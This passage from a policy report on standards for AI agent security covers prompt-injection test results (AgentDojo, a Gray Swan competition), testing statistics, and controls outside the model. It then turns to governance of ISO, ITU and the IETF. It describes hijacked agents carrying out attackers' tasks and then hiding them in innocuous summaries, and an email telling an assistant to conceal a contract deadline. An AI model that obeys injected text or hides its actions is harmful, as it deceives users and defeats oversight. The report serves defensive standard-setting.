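The choice of attacker is harder to deal with. CAISI tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack an agent built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

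The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests a real attacker would not need to know much about the target's systems.

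This agent would have done fairly well on a standard that only listed known attacks. The model resisted those attacks better than its predecessor, but that was little evidence of how it would handle attacks nobody had tried yet.

CAISI also found that averages can mislead. It tested five attacker tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. CAISI therefore suggests looking at each task separately. A customer would care far more about the ransom than the harmless email.

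### What attackers achieved in 2026

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

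Despite the low rate of 0.5%, attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A standard with a pass mark would have to specify exactly what the tester counts, and how. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests published in October, scored the same runs once with a language model as judge and once with fixed rules, and got different averages.

| Test | One way of counting | Another way |
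|---|---|---|
| Competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of attempts succeeded | Attackers succeeded in 35% of scenarios |
| Competition, all models | 3.2% of attempts succeeded | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging succeeded |
| *INFUSE*, average | 15.4% by fixed rules | 19.6% by an AI judge |

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. Participants also spread their efforts unevenly across models. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work, so participants could not adapt to the agent's response within a conversation.

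Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A laboratory that built its tests by attacking a weak model could therefore pass a stronger one too easily.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers' success rate after 15 attempts on another Gray Swan test was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

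### What a pass means

Suppose a standard required an agent to resist 300 doctored invoices without a single failure. As in the test of expiring credentials, a pass would give 95% confidence that such invoices fool the agent less than about 1% of the time.

A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and sending 100 invoices takes little effort. To show a rate below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, an attacker facing a true rate of 0.1% would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries.

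The test would also misclassify some products. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about 26% of the time. If Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a fair and independent sample of what attackers try, zero successes would support a rate below about 2.3%.

Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The calculation also assumes that the tester draws them from the attacks the agent will face. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which automated attack tools tended to find one trick that worked and reword it. One tool collected 7,132 successful attacks and another 4,282. Researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks,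 which at worst hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

Suppose the 300 invoices in the standard's test contained only ten tricks, each worded 30 ways, and that all wordings of a trick succeed or fail together. The tester has then effectively made ten attempts, so a perfect score would support only the claim that fewer than about 26% of such tricks work.

Adaptive attackers also violate the assumption, because they learn from each failure and change the next attempt. In the same study, ready-made attacks on hardened agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers picked those tasks as known weak spots, but a test with a fixed list of attacks would have missed the adaptive attackers.

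Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks got through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some scenarios probably resisted almost every attack, so further attempts on them rarely succeeded.

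A laboratory should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts rather than calculate the later figures from the first. Few developers publish such figures. When VentureBeat compared three developers, only one had released results by number of attempts.

### When a certificate stops describing the product

A certificate for the invoice agent would describe the version the laboratory tested. In one of its prompt injection tests, run without added safeguards, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 31.5% for its Opus 4.8 model, 3.7% for Opus 5, 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. A vendor could switch the agent from one of these models to another without changing its name, screens or permissions.

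Results can also depend on a model's settings. The 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 was measured with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Without it, the rate was 17.8%. Opus 5's rate was slightly lower with extended thinking than without it.

An update can also improve one result and worsen another, which a single grade for "agent security" would hide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents.

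Memory can change an agent's behavior even if nobody updates the agent. If the invoice agent keeps notes, a fraudulent email in March might lead it to record that a supplier has changed banks, and it might act on that note in June. Tools raise a similar problem. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, other agents and data sources as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

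EU law calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues find the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification particularly hard to draw for agents. For example, a vendor could plan for an agent to take notes without being able to predict how those notes will affect what it does.

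Some test results survive these changes better than others. Suppose the payment interface checks every payee against a list that the agent cannot edit.

| Change after testing | Is the test of the payee list still valid? | Is the test of the model still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | Yes | No |
| Someone turns on extended thinking | Yes | No |
| The agent stores a new note about a supplier | Yes | Uncertain |
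| The company connects a second payment tool | Only if the tool uses the same check | No |
| Someone lets the agent edit the list | No | Probably, but it matters more |

A single certificate for the whole product would have to lapse whenever any part changed, so a vendor that updates its model every few weeks would be testing constantly. Assessing the payment controls and the model separately would be more practical. A certificate for the payment controls could last until someone changes those controls or adds a way around them, while a report on the model would list the exact version and settings tested and expire when either changes.

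### Controls outside the model

A standard can set requirements for the system around a model without guaranteeing how the model behaves. Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and call for system designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. For example, if an agent may pay only the payees on an approved list, a tester can check that limit by sending forbidden requests straight to the payment interface, as if the model had already been fooled. The tester doesn't need a clever attacker to do this.

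Human approval can be made testable too. The competition showed that a hijacked agent can carry out a harmful action and then give the user an ordinary summary. A manager who approves payments based on such summaries offers little protection. A standard could require the approval screen to take the payee, account number and amount directly from the payment request, not from the agent's description. The tester would make the agent describe one payment while requesting another, and check which one appears on the screen.

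A stop function is equally suitable for a standard. The standard could require that no payment request leave the system more than, say, ten seconds after the stop command. ISO and IEC already have a technical specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which Pustozerova and colleagues describe as covering how something outside an AI system can take control of it. The controller need not be a person, which is useful when an agent acts faster than people can follow.

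System-level defences can reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on one set of tests, but on another the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. Many companies would accept that reduction for agents that handle payments. However, the 0% attack success rate comes from a single benchmark and needs the same caution as any other perfect score.

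The more serious objection is that outside controls can't distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. The harmful actions in the competition were deliberately close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so a permission check would allow this, and few people would want to approve every such action by hand.

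Koch and Wellbrock have a category for requirements that a system cannot reliably enforce while it runs but that someone can check afterwards from the records. The missed deadline belongs in this category. A log would show that the agent marked the message as read just after opening the marketing email, but the deadline might have passed by the time anyone looked.

### A test method without a pass mark

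A standard can also specify how to test a model's resistance to attack without saying what result is good enough. Standards for safes work somewhat like this. An American safe rated TL-15 has withstood a skilled attacker with specified tools for 15 minutes of working time. Buyers understand that a burglar could still open it, and those with more to protect can choose a higher rating.

For agents, the method would need to fix at least:

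- what the attackers know about the agent and its task, and whether they can see its replies
- how many attempts they get, and how long they may spend adapting
- which harmful actions count, with a separate result for each
- who or what decides whether an attack succeeded
- the model version, settings and safeguards in use

Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that a benchmark's design can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms.

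The standard should not list specific attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers do. A standard that takes three years to write can't change that quickly, but it can require laboratories to test with a collection of attacks that somebody else updates, together with new attacks devised for the product. The material for such a collection exists, because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute receive the competition's full data and its organisers plan to repeat it every quarter. ITU's planned report on methods for evaluating agents could describe how to use the collection.

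Testing agents differs from testing safes in two ways. Unlike a safe, an agent can change after it is tested. Laboratories also agree fairly well on what a skilled burglar with a drill can do, but two red teams may differ greatly in ability, so their results for two products would not be comparable. Laboratories could reduce this problem by having each team also attack a common reference agent and report its success rate, which would show buyers how strong the team was.

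### Recording what went wrong

Better records of real attacks would eventually help committees decide which tests matter. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents, and relatively few documented real-world incidents compared with the large academic literature. Attackers still mostly prefer phishing and stolen passwords, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on a model.

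One proposal, drawing on 23 experts, sets out what an incident report should contain. The input and output may be enough for an ordinary AI system, but for an agent, the investigator needs the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm, including the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to memory, which other agents it dealt with, and who had delegated authority to whom. Under the proposal, the report should also distinguish how much autonomy the agent was using from how much it could have used.

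Such a report on the note about the supplier's bank would link the fraudulent email in March to the memory entry and then to the payment in June. A log covering only the day of the payment would show the agent correctly following its own notes.

A requirement to record these events would be fairly easy to test, because an auditor can trigger each one and look for the entry. Deciding how much to report, and to whom, is harder. The experts warned that reports could leak confidential data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Privacy law limits what a company may keep, and clocks across a distributed system may not match, which makes events hard to put in order. What a log should contain also depends on its purpose. An engineer reproducing an incident may need the full model settings, while a court may care more about proof that nobody altered the log.

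### What is ready for requirements?

On this evidence, a committee could write requirements for a good part of agent security now.

| Part of agent security | What a standard could contain now |
|---|---|
| Separate identities, expiring credentials, payee lists and spending limits | Requirements |
| Stopping the agent | A requirement with a time limit |
| Human approval | Requirements on what the approver sees; guidance on which actions need approval |
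| Logs | Requirements on the minimum events to record |
| Incident reports | Requirements on a few basic fields; guidance on the rest |
| Changes after testing | Requirements for the company to record changes and repeat affected tests |
| Resistance to prompt injection | A test method and a duty to report results, with no pass mark |
| Goal drift and the behaviour of groups of agents | Guidance |

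The requirements on changes apply to the company rather than the agent, so they would fit into a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. They would make the standard more specific, because an auditor could pick a recent model update and ask for the results of the tests run after it.

Setting a pass mark for resistance to prompt injection would do more harm than good now. If a committee had set one in early 2025 using the attacks then known, an agent could have passed even though a new attack succeeded against it four times out of five. Vendors would also have a reason to train their models on the official attacks, which would improve their scores much more than their security. A committee could reconsider once different laboratories get similar results for the same agent and those results predict how well it resists attackers who have never seen the test.

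## Can any standards body be neutral and accepted everywhere?

A committee could start now on requirements for payee lists, expiring credentials and stop functions. Several organisations could host it, but governments and companies disagree about which of them to trust. WTO law doesn't settle the disagreement, because the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* names no specific international standards bodies (US Commerce Department, *What are International Standards?*). Instead, the WTO committee that oversees the treaty adopted six principles in 2000 for how such bodies should work.

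### The six principles

| Principle | What a body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish its plans, drafts and results, and leave time for comments |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Give all of them a real chance to contribute, and favour no supplier, country or region |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulators, markets and new technology |
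| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part |

McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, studied how far 260 regional trade agreements had taken up the principles. They call the principles arguably the committee's most important decision in more than 20 years.

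Governments read the principles differently. The United States holds that any body that follows them can write an international standard, including private bodies in which American companies have strong influence. The EU's trade agreements usually name ISO, IEC and ITU as international standards bodies. The United States might therefore be more willing than the EU to accept an IETF specification for agents as an international standard.

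The principles also deal mostly with procedure. A body could follow them fairly well and still produce a standard that suits one country's companies, if those companies did most of the drafting.

### Who takes part, decides and pays

| Venue | Who takes part | Who decides | Who pays | Main work on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote each | National bodies, buyers of standards, experts' employers | Guidance on attacks against AI; a planned definition of agents |
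| ITU | Governments, companies, universities | Governments, on the more sensitive texts | Governments and other members | 25 security items |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Working groups and a steering group | Participants, sponsors, the Internet Society | Drafts on agent identity; a proposed group on agent communication |
| W3C, the web's standards body | Members' staff; anyone in a community group | Members, by consensus | Mostly its members | A community group on agent protocols |
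| Linux Foundation | Companies and developers | Each project's maintainers | Mostly corporate members | MCP and A2A |
| Five Eyes agencies | Six agencies from five countries | The same agencies | Taxpayers | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* |

ISO and IEC do well on impartiality because each country has one vote. If 40 national bodies voted on a standard for agents, 30 would have to approve it, so neither the United States nor China could stop it alone. European countries together have many more votes than either country, and American companies have long complained about this. ISO and IEC do worse on transparency because working drafts circulate mainly inside committees and most finished standards cost money.

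A single government has more power at ITU. Under the Traditional Approval Process, one government at the meeting can block a text by opposing it. This protects a country from a standard it dislikes, but a dispute between two governments can also stop work that everyone else wants. ITU-T Study Group 17, the security group, restricts its plenary meetings to members, although its chair offers free passes to invited experts.

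Taiwan belongs to the WTO and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a member of ISO, IEC or ITU. On a strict reading of the openness principle, that counts against all three, though governments still treat them as international bodies.

A Taiwanese engineer can join an IETF mailing list without any government's permission. The IETF has no members and takes no formal votes. Working group chairs look for "rough consensus", which means that the group has considered every objection but need not have satisfied everyone who objected. IETF standards are free to read. The IETF is probably the most open of these bodies to individuals, but it does not guarantee governments a say.

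W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group met several times in late 2025. Anyone can join a W3C community group, but its reports are not W3C standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. One IETF group, for example, is working on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites.

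### MCP and A2A

Companies created the two best-known agent protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Both companies have since given their protocols to the Linux Foundation. MCP belongs to a fund there, the Agentic AI Foundation, whose corporate members oversee the budget while the project's maintainers keep control of the technical work.

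This arrangement prevents one company from withdrawing the protocol or charging rivals to use it. Anybody can propose a change, but no country has a right to take part in decisions, and the maintainers can move faster than some users would like. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the version of 28 July 2026 as a break with the standard developers had known. A contract that required an invoice agent to "support MCP" would therefore need to name a version.

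The foundations do best on relevance, because people already use what they produce. The five countries' guidance on agents also does well on relevance, and anyone can read and adapt it for free. But it does worse on openness than every other venue in the table, because no other country had a right to join.

### The IETF's meeting in Vienna

On 23 July 2026, the IETF held a two-hour meeting on whether to form a working group on protocols for agents. The draft record, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), gives the results of several non-binding polls:

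| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The participants supported doing the work but not the proposed plan. The last two rows should worry the organisers more, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement them, and nobody is required to use an IETF standard.

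Eight people presented the case for the group. Five worked for the Chinese companies Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba, two for Cisco and one for Nokia. None came from Anthropic or Google. A co-chair compiled the minutes with an AI agent and marked the affiliations as provisional.

That absence mattered when the group discussed the presenters' proposal for a new "session" layer, which would keep track of a long interaction among several agents, including interruptions and cancellations. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP, which came out five days later, would remove its own sessions. Another asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, who already handle such interactions at scale, would rebuild their protocols on top of something new. An MCP developer had proposed an edit to the group's charter, though, which was some sign of cooperation.

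### ITU and the IETF on agent identity

Before a bank accepts a payment request from the invoice agent, the bank needs to know who owns the agent and what the owner allows it to do. Both ITU and the IETF are working on this.

In its letter of 26 June 2026, ITU-T Study Group 17 asked the IETF to draw up a table of overlaps between their projects. It also proposed that they agree on a common way of identifying agents and people, starting from an ITU draft on terminology and design guidelines. It further proposed that they look for ways to "align the leadership of the two organizations". It asked for action by 31 August.

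The IETF plans to rely on its existing groups. Its slides for the Vienna meeting leave agent identity to WIMSE, which works on identities for running software, and permissions to the group responsible for OAuth. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes a draft that applies these groups' existing specifications to agents. An agent would prove its identity with mutual transport layer security, for instance, and OAuth would record what its user had authorised. On the WIMSE mailing list, Bu (2026) suggested keeping the agent's credentials behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. If a hidden line in an invoice caused the model to request a payment, that component could still reject it.

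Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU group, told the Vienna meeting to use ITU's work and not redefine identity work that others were already doing. IETF engineers could fairly say the same to ITU, since OAuth was in wide use long before ITU began working on agents.

The two sides agree more on substance than on who should lead. In slides for an ITU workshop in March, Comparin divided an agent's identity into layers and filled most of them with existing technology, including OAuth and WIMSE. ITU and the IETF have also successfully split work before. The certificates that secure websites use ITU's X.509 format, and the IETF wrote the rules for using that format on the internet. The two bodies could divide the work on agent identity in a similar way.

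They might start with a gap that Naveed Ihsanullah raised in Vienna. OAuth and WIMSE deal with short-lived credentials for running programs, but an audit is useful only if somebody can still identify the person or company responsible for the agent. If the invoice agent paid a fraudster in March and nobody noticed until June, an expired 15-minute credential might not be enough to trace the agent's owner. ITU's planned manifest, which would tie an agent to its operator's declared purpose, might help.

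The IETF replied to the letter on 1 September, according to ITU (2026). Only account holders can open ITU's copy of the reply, IETF's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026), which limits transparency in a dispute of wide public interest.

An earlier exchange suggests why an agreement between leaders might not achieve much. In 2025 the same ITU group asked for help with a common definition of zero trust, the principle of verifying every request. In its reply on zero trust (2025), the IETF said that its community had reached no consensus on wanting to do the work, and that this did not imply agreement with any outcome. ITU's leaders represent an organisation of governments and can expect official answers to their official requests, but IETF leaders cannot commit thousands of individual participants to another body's plan.

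In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, Taddei compares the scale of the task to that of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model four decades ago. ISO and the CCITT, then ITU's standards committee, developed OSI as a common design for computer networks, and the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported it. Engineers still teach the model, but official backing was not enough to make people switch to it, and most networks adopted the simpler internet protocols that the IETF maintained.

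### The United States and China

Both governments see standards as a way to help their own companies. NIST says its agent initiative should let agents work together smoothly "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The Commerce Department's instruction to seek dominance for American AI standards is clearer evidence, because NIST's phrase is about technology rather than standards committees.

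The United States and China also disagree about which bodies should work on AI standards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised the AI efforts of several bodies, including ITU, in some cases for Chinese companies' influence over standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China published its own plan for global AI governance the same month and supported standards work through ITU, ISO and IEC.

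American suspicion of ITU has some basis. In 2019, Huawei and Chinese state operators proposed that ITU develop "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. The IETF objected that it saw no need for a replacement and that overlapping work would do harm. Several Western governments also opposed the proposal, which failed. Chinese and South Korean members supplied most of the written contributions to the security group's meeting in June 2026, while American members supplied one.

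That last figure reflects Chinese influence, but also the fact that some American companies send ITU nothing, so it cannot reflect their views. The security group is also less Chinese than the document count suggests. Taddei works for Broadcom, an American company. The contacts listed in ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026) come from Broadcom, China Unicom, the French company Thales, a Chinese government research institute and a South African one. Small companies can contribute too. In August, a Ukrainian firm, Management Company Elixir, drafted a reply to another ITU group about its text on how agents from different makers should work together.

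China does not depend on ITU either. Its companies supplied most of the speakers in Vienna, and Chinese developers took their own Agent Network Protocol to the W3C community group. A 2024 Chinese government plan called for more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, including standards on agents. If a global standard arrives late, China may already have its own.

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, and Britain said it would seek an agreement on human oversight during its G20 presidency in 2027. President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Agreements like these could give a standards committee a shared aim, but the committee would still have to decide which payments need human approval and what the person approving them has to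 see.

*Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026) opens its discussion of the UN's role with two obstacles: the rivalry between the United States and China, and the fact that private companies hold most AI capabilities. ITU is a UN agency, so it faces both.

### Companies in the committee room

Companies, like governments, can gain from shaping standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21, the committee drafting the EU's harmonised standards for AI. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies.

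The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and counting members does not show who changed the text. Some consultants may represent small firms or public bodies. Companies also employ many of the people who know how agents fail, so a committee without them would probably write worse requirements. But the imbalance is large enough to affect whether a committee chooses a strict rule or a convenient one.

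A company can weaken a standard without winning a vote. Suppose a draft said that an agent "shall" pay only accounts on an approved supplier list. Vendors whose products lacked such a list could argue that "should" would leave more room for innovation. If the other participants agreed, that one-word change would mean a tester could no longer fail a product for ignoring the provision.

Companies, including those based outside Europe, can be voting members of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Since July 2023, EU law has required that only national standards bodies take the key decisions on standards the European Commission requests. This limits corporate votes on those decisions, but companies can still send most of the experts who write the drafts.

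Companies influence each venue differently. At ISO, a multinational can have employees on several national delegations. At the IETF, participants speak for themselves, but their employers usually pay their salaries and travel costs. The industry foundations give companies influence by design, which is at least easy to see, whereas a reader of an ISO standard cannot tell who proposed which sentence.

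### The cost of a seat

Suppose a consumer group in Nairobi wanted standards for payment agents to protect people whose money went astray. It might send someone to three IETF meetings, two ITU plenaries and two ISO meetings in a year. At, say, $4,000 a trip, that would cost $28,000 before salaries. A large vendor could easily afford that, but the same amount could pay one of the group's staff for a year.

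Fees add to the cost of taking part. A company normally pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join ITU's standards sector as a full member, although some from developing countries pay 3,975. ISO works through national bodies, some of which charge experts to sit on their committees. If a country's national body doesn't follow ISO's work on AI, a consumer group there may have no committee to join.

Each venue has partial remedies. The IETF's mailing lists are free, and it waives the fee for remote participants who cannot afford it. ITU's focus group on agent identity is free and open to non-members, and ITU pays for some delegates from developing countries to attend its meetings. ITU probably does best of these bodies on the development principle.

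Even where entry is free, taking part takes time. The ITU letter lists 25 projects on agents, and the IETF's slides name five other places to discuss related topics. Someone with one day a week to spare could not follow them all, so this fragmentation favours organisations with large staffs. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that the people who govern the internet and those who govern AI must come together. Small civil society groups would then have fewer meetings to attend.

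### Rivals have agreed before

The history of mobile phone standards is the best reason for optimism. Countries used competing systems for 3G, including one that China developed itself. For 5G, American, Chinese, European and Korean companies agreed on a single family of standards through 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, even though their governments were arguing over Huawei at the time.

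That fight nearly damaged the standards work. After the US government restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from committees that included Huawei, for fear of breaking the law. In June 2020 the government changed its rules to let them share technology with Huawei to develop standards, evidently because it decided that American absence would do more harm than cooperation.

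Payment cards are a closer comparison for the invoice agent. American Express, Discover, Mastercard, Visa, Japan's JCB and China's UnionPay jointly own EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards. The companies compete for customers, but a card is more useful if shops everywhere can read it. Makers of agents already have a similar interest in compatibility. At the Vienna meeting, an Alibaba employee mentioned that the company was deploying MCP, a protocol from an American rival.

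Andrew Shikiar makes the commercial case for shared standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. Merchants and banks need to check that a person authorised an agent's purchase and can withdraw that authority, and he doubts that any one company can provide this for everyone. Google and Mastercard have each published a framework for such payments. The FIDO Alliance would benefit from more work on shared standards, but a bank would find it easier to support one method than a different one for every vendor.

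Countries may fail to agree on a standard even when everyone would gain from one. In 2003, China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of the one used with Wi-Fi elsewhere. It postponed the rule under American pressure and proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC as an international standard. Their members voted for the rival American design in 2006, and China complained that the process had been unfair.

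Committees sometimes avoid such a result by including both options. ISO and IEC have standardised Chinese encryption algorithms alongside American and European ones. A standard for agent credentials could do the same, which would make it easier for every government to accept. But if a Chinese supplier's agent signed its requests with one algorithm and a German bank supported only another, the bank could not check the requests even though both followed the standard.

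### Who should lead?

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any American AI regulator would answer to the president because of a June 2026 Supreme Court decision. He proposes a new independent board to write requirements for leading AI companies, and auditors to check that the companies meet them.

His model is international accounting. The profession set up a standards committee in London in 1973, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". In 2001 its successor became independent of the industry. The board's members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

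This design deals well with company influence, whereas the existing bodies mostly rely on participants' voluntary restraint. However, the accounting board took 28 years to become independent, and it did so only after the American securities regulator refused to recognise the old committee's rules. The two countries that matter most for AI are also exceptions to the model's success. The United States never adopted the international standards for its own companies, and China follows national standards that it has largely aligned with the international ones.

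The proposal also concerns companies that develop the most advanced models, so a firm that builds an invoice agent on someone else's model might fall outside it. A board of independent experts might not satisfy the WTO's openness principle, because countries would have no right to take part in its decisions.

The existing bodies have more modest ambitions. ITU-T Study Group 17 wants to lead on AI security within ITU and coordinate with other organisations. It recently invited the ISO/IEC committees on security and AI and the OpenID Foundation to the focus group. The IETF held a session in March to survey agent work at W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. Its chairs acknowledged at the Vienna meeting that they could refer to other organisations' work but not direct it.

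Dividing the work among several bodies is more realistic than having one body lead. The IETF and the industry foundations could specify the messages that agents exchange, since developers already use their protocols. ISO and IEC could write the requirements and tests, because their national votes give governments a reason to accept the result, and because certifiers already work with their standards. ITU could bring in governments and telecoms companies that rarely attend the IETF, particularly those from developing countries. It could also work on the lasting record of who is responsible for an agent.

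Under that arrangement, an ISO/IEC requirement on expiring credentials could cite an IETF specification for the message that carries the expiry time. The ISO/IEC committee would have to cite a particular version, and someone would have to check whether each new version still met the requirement. No organization has yet offered to do that for agents.
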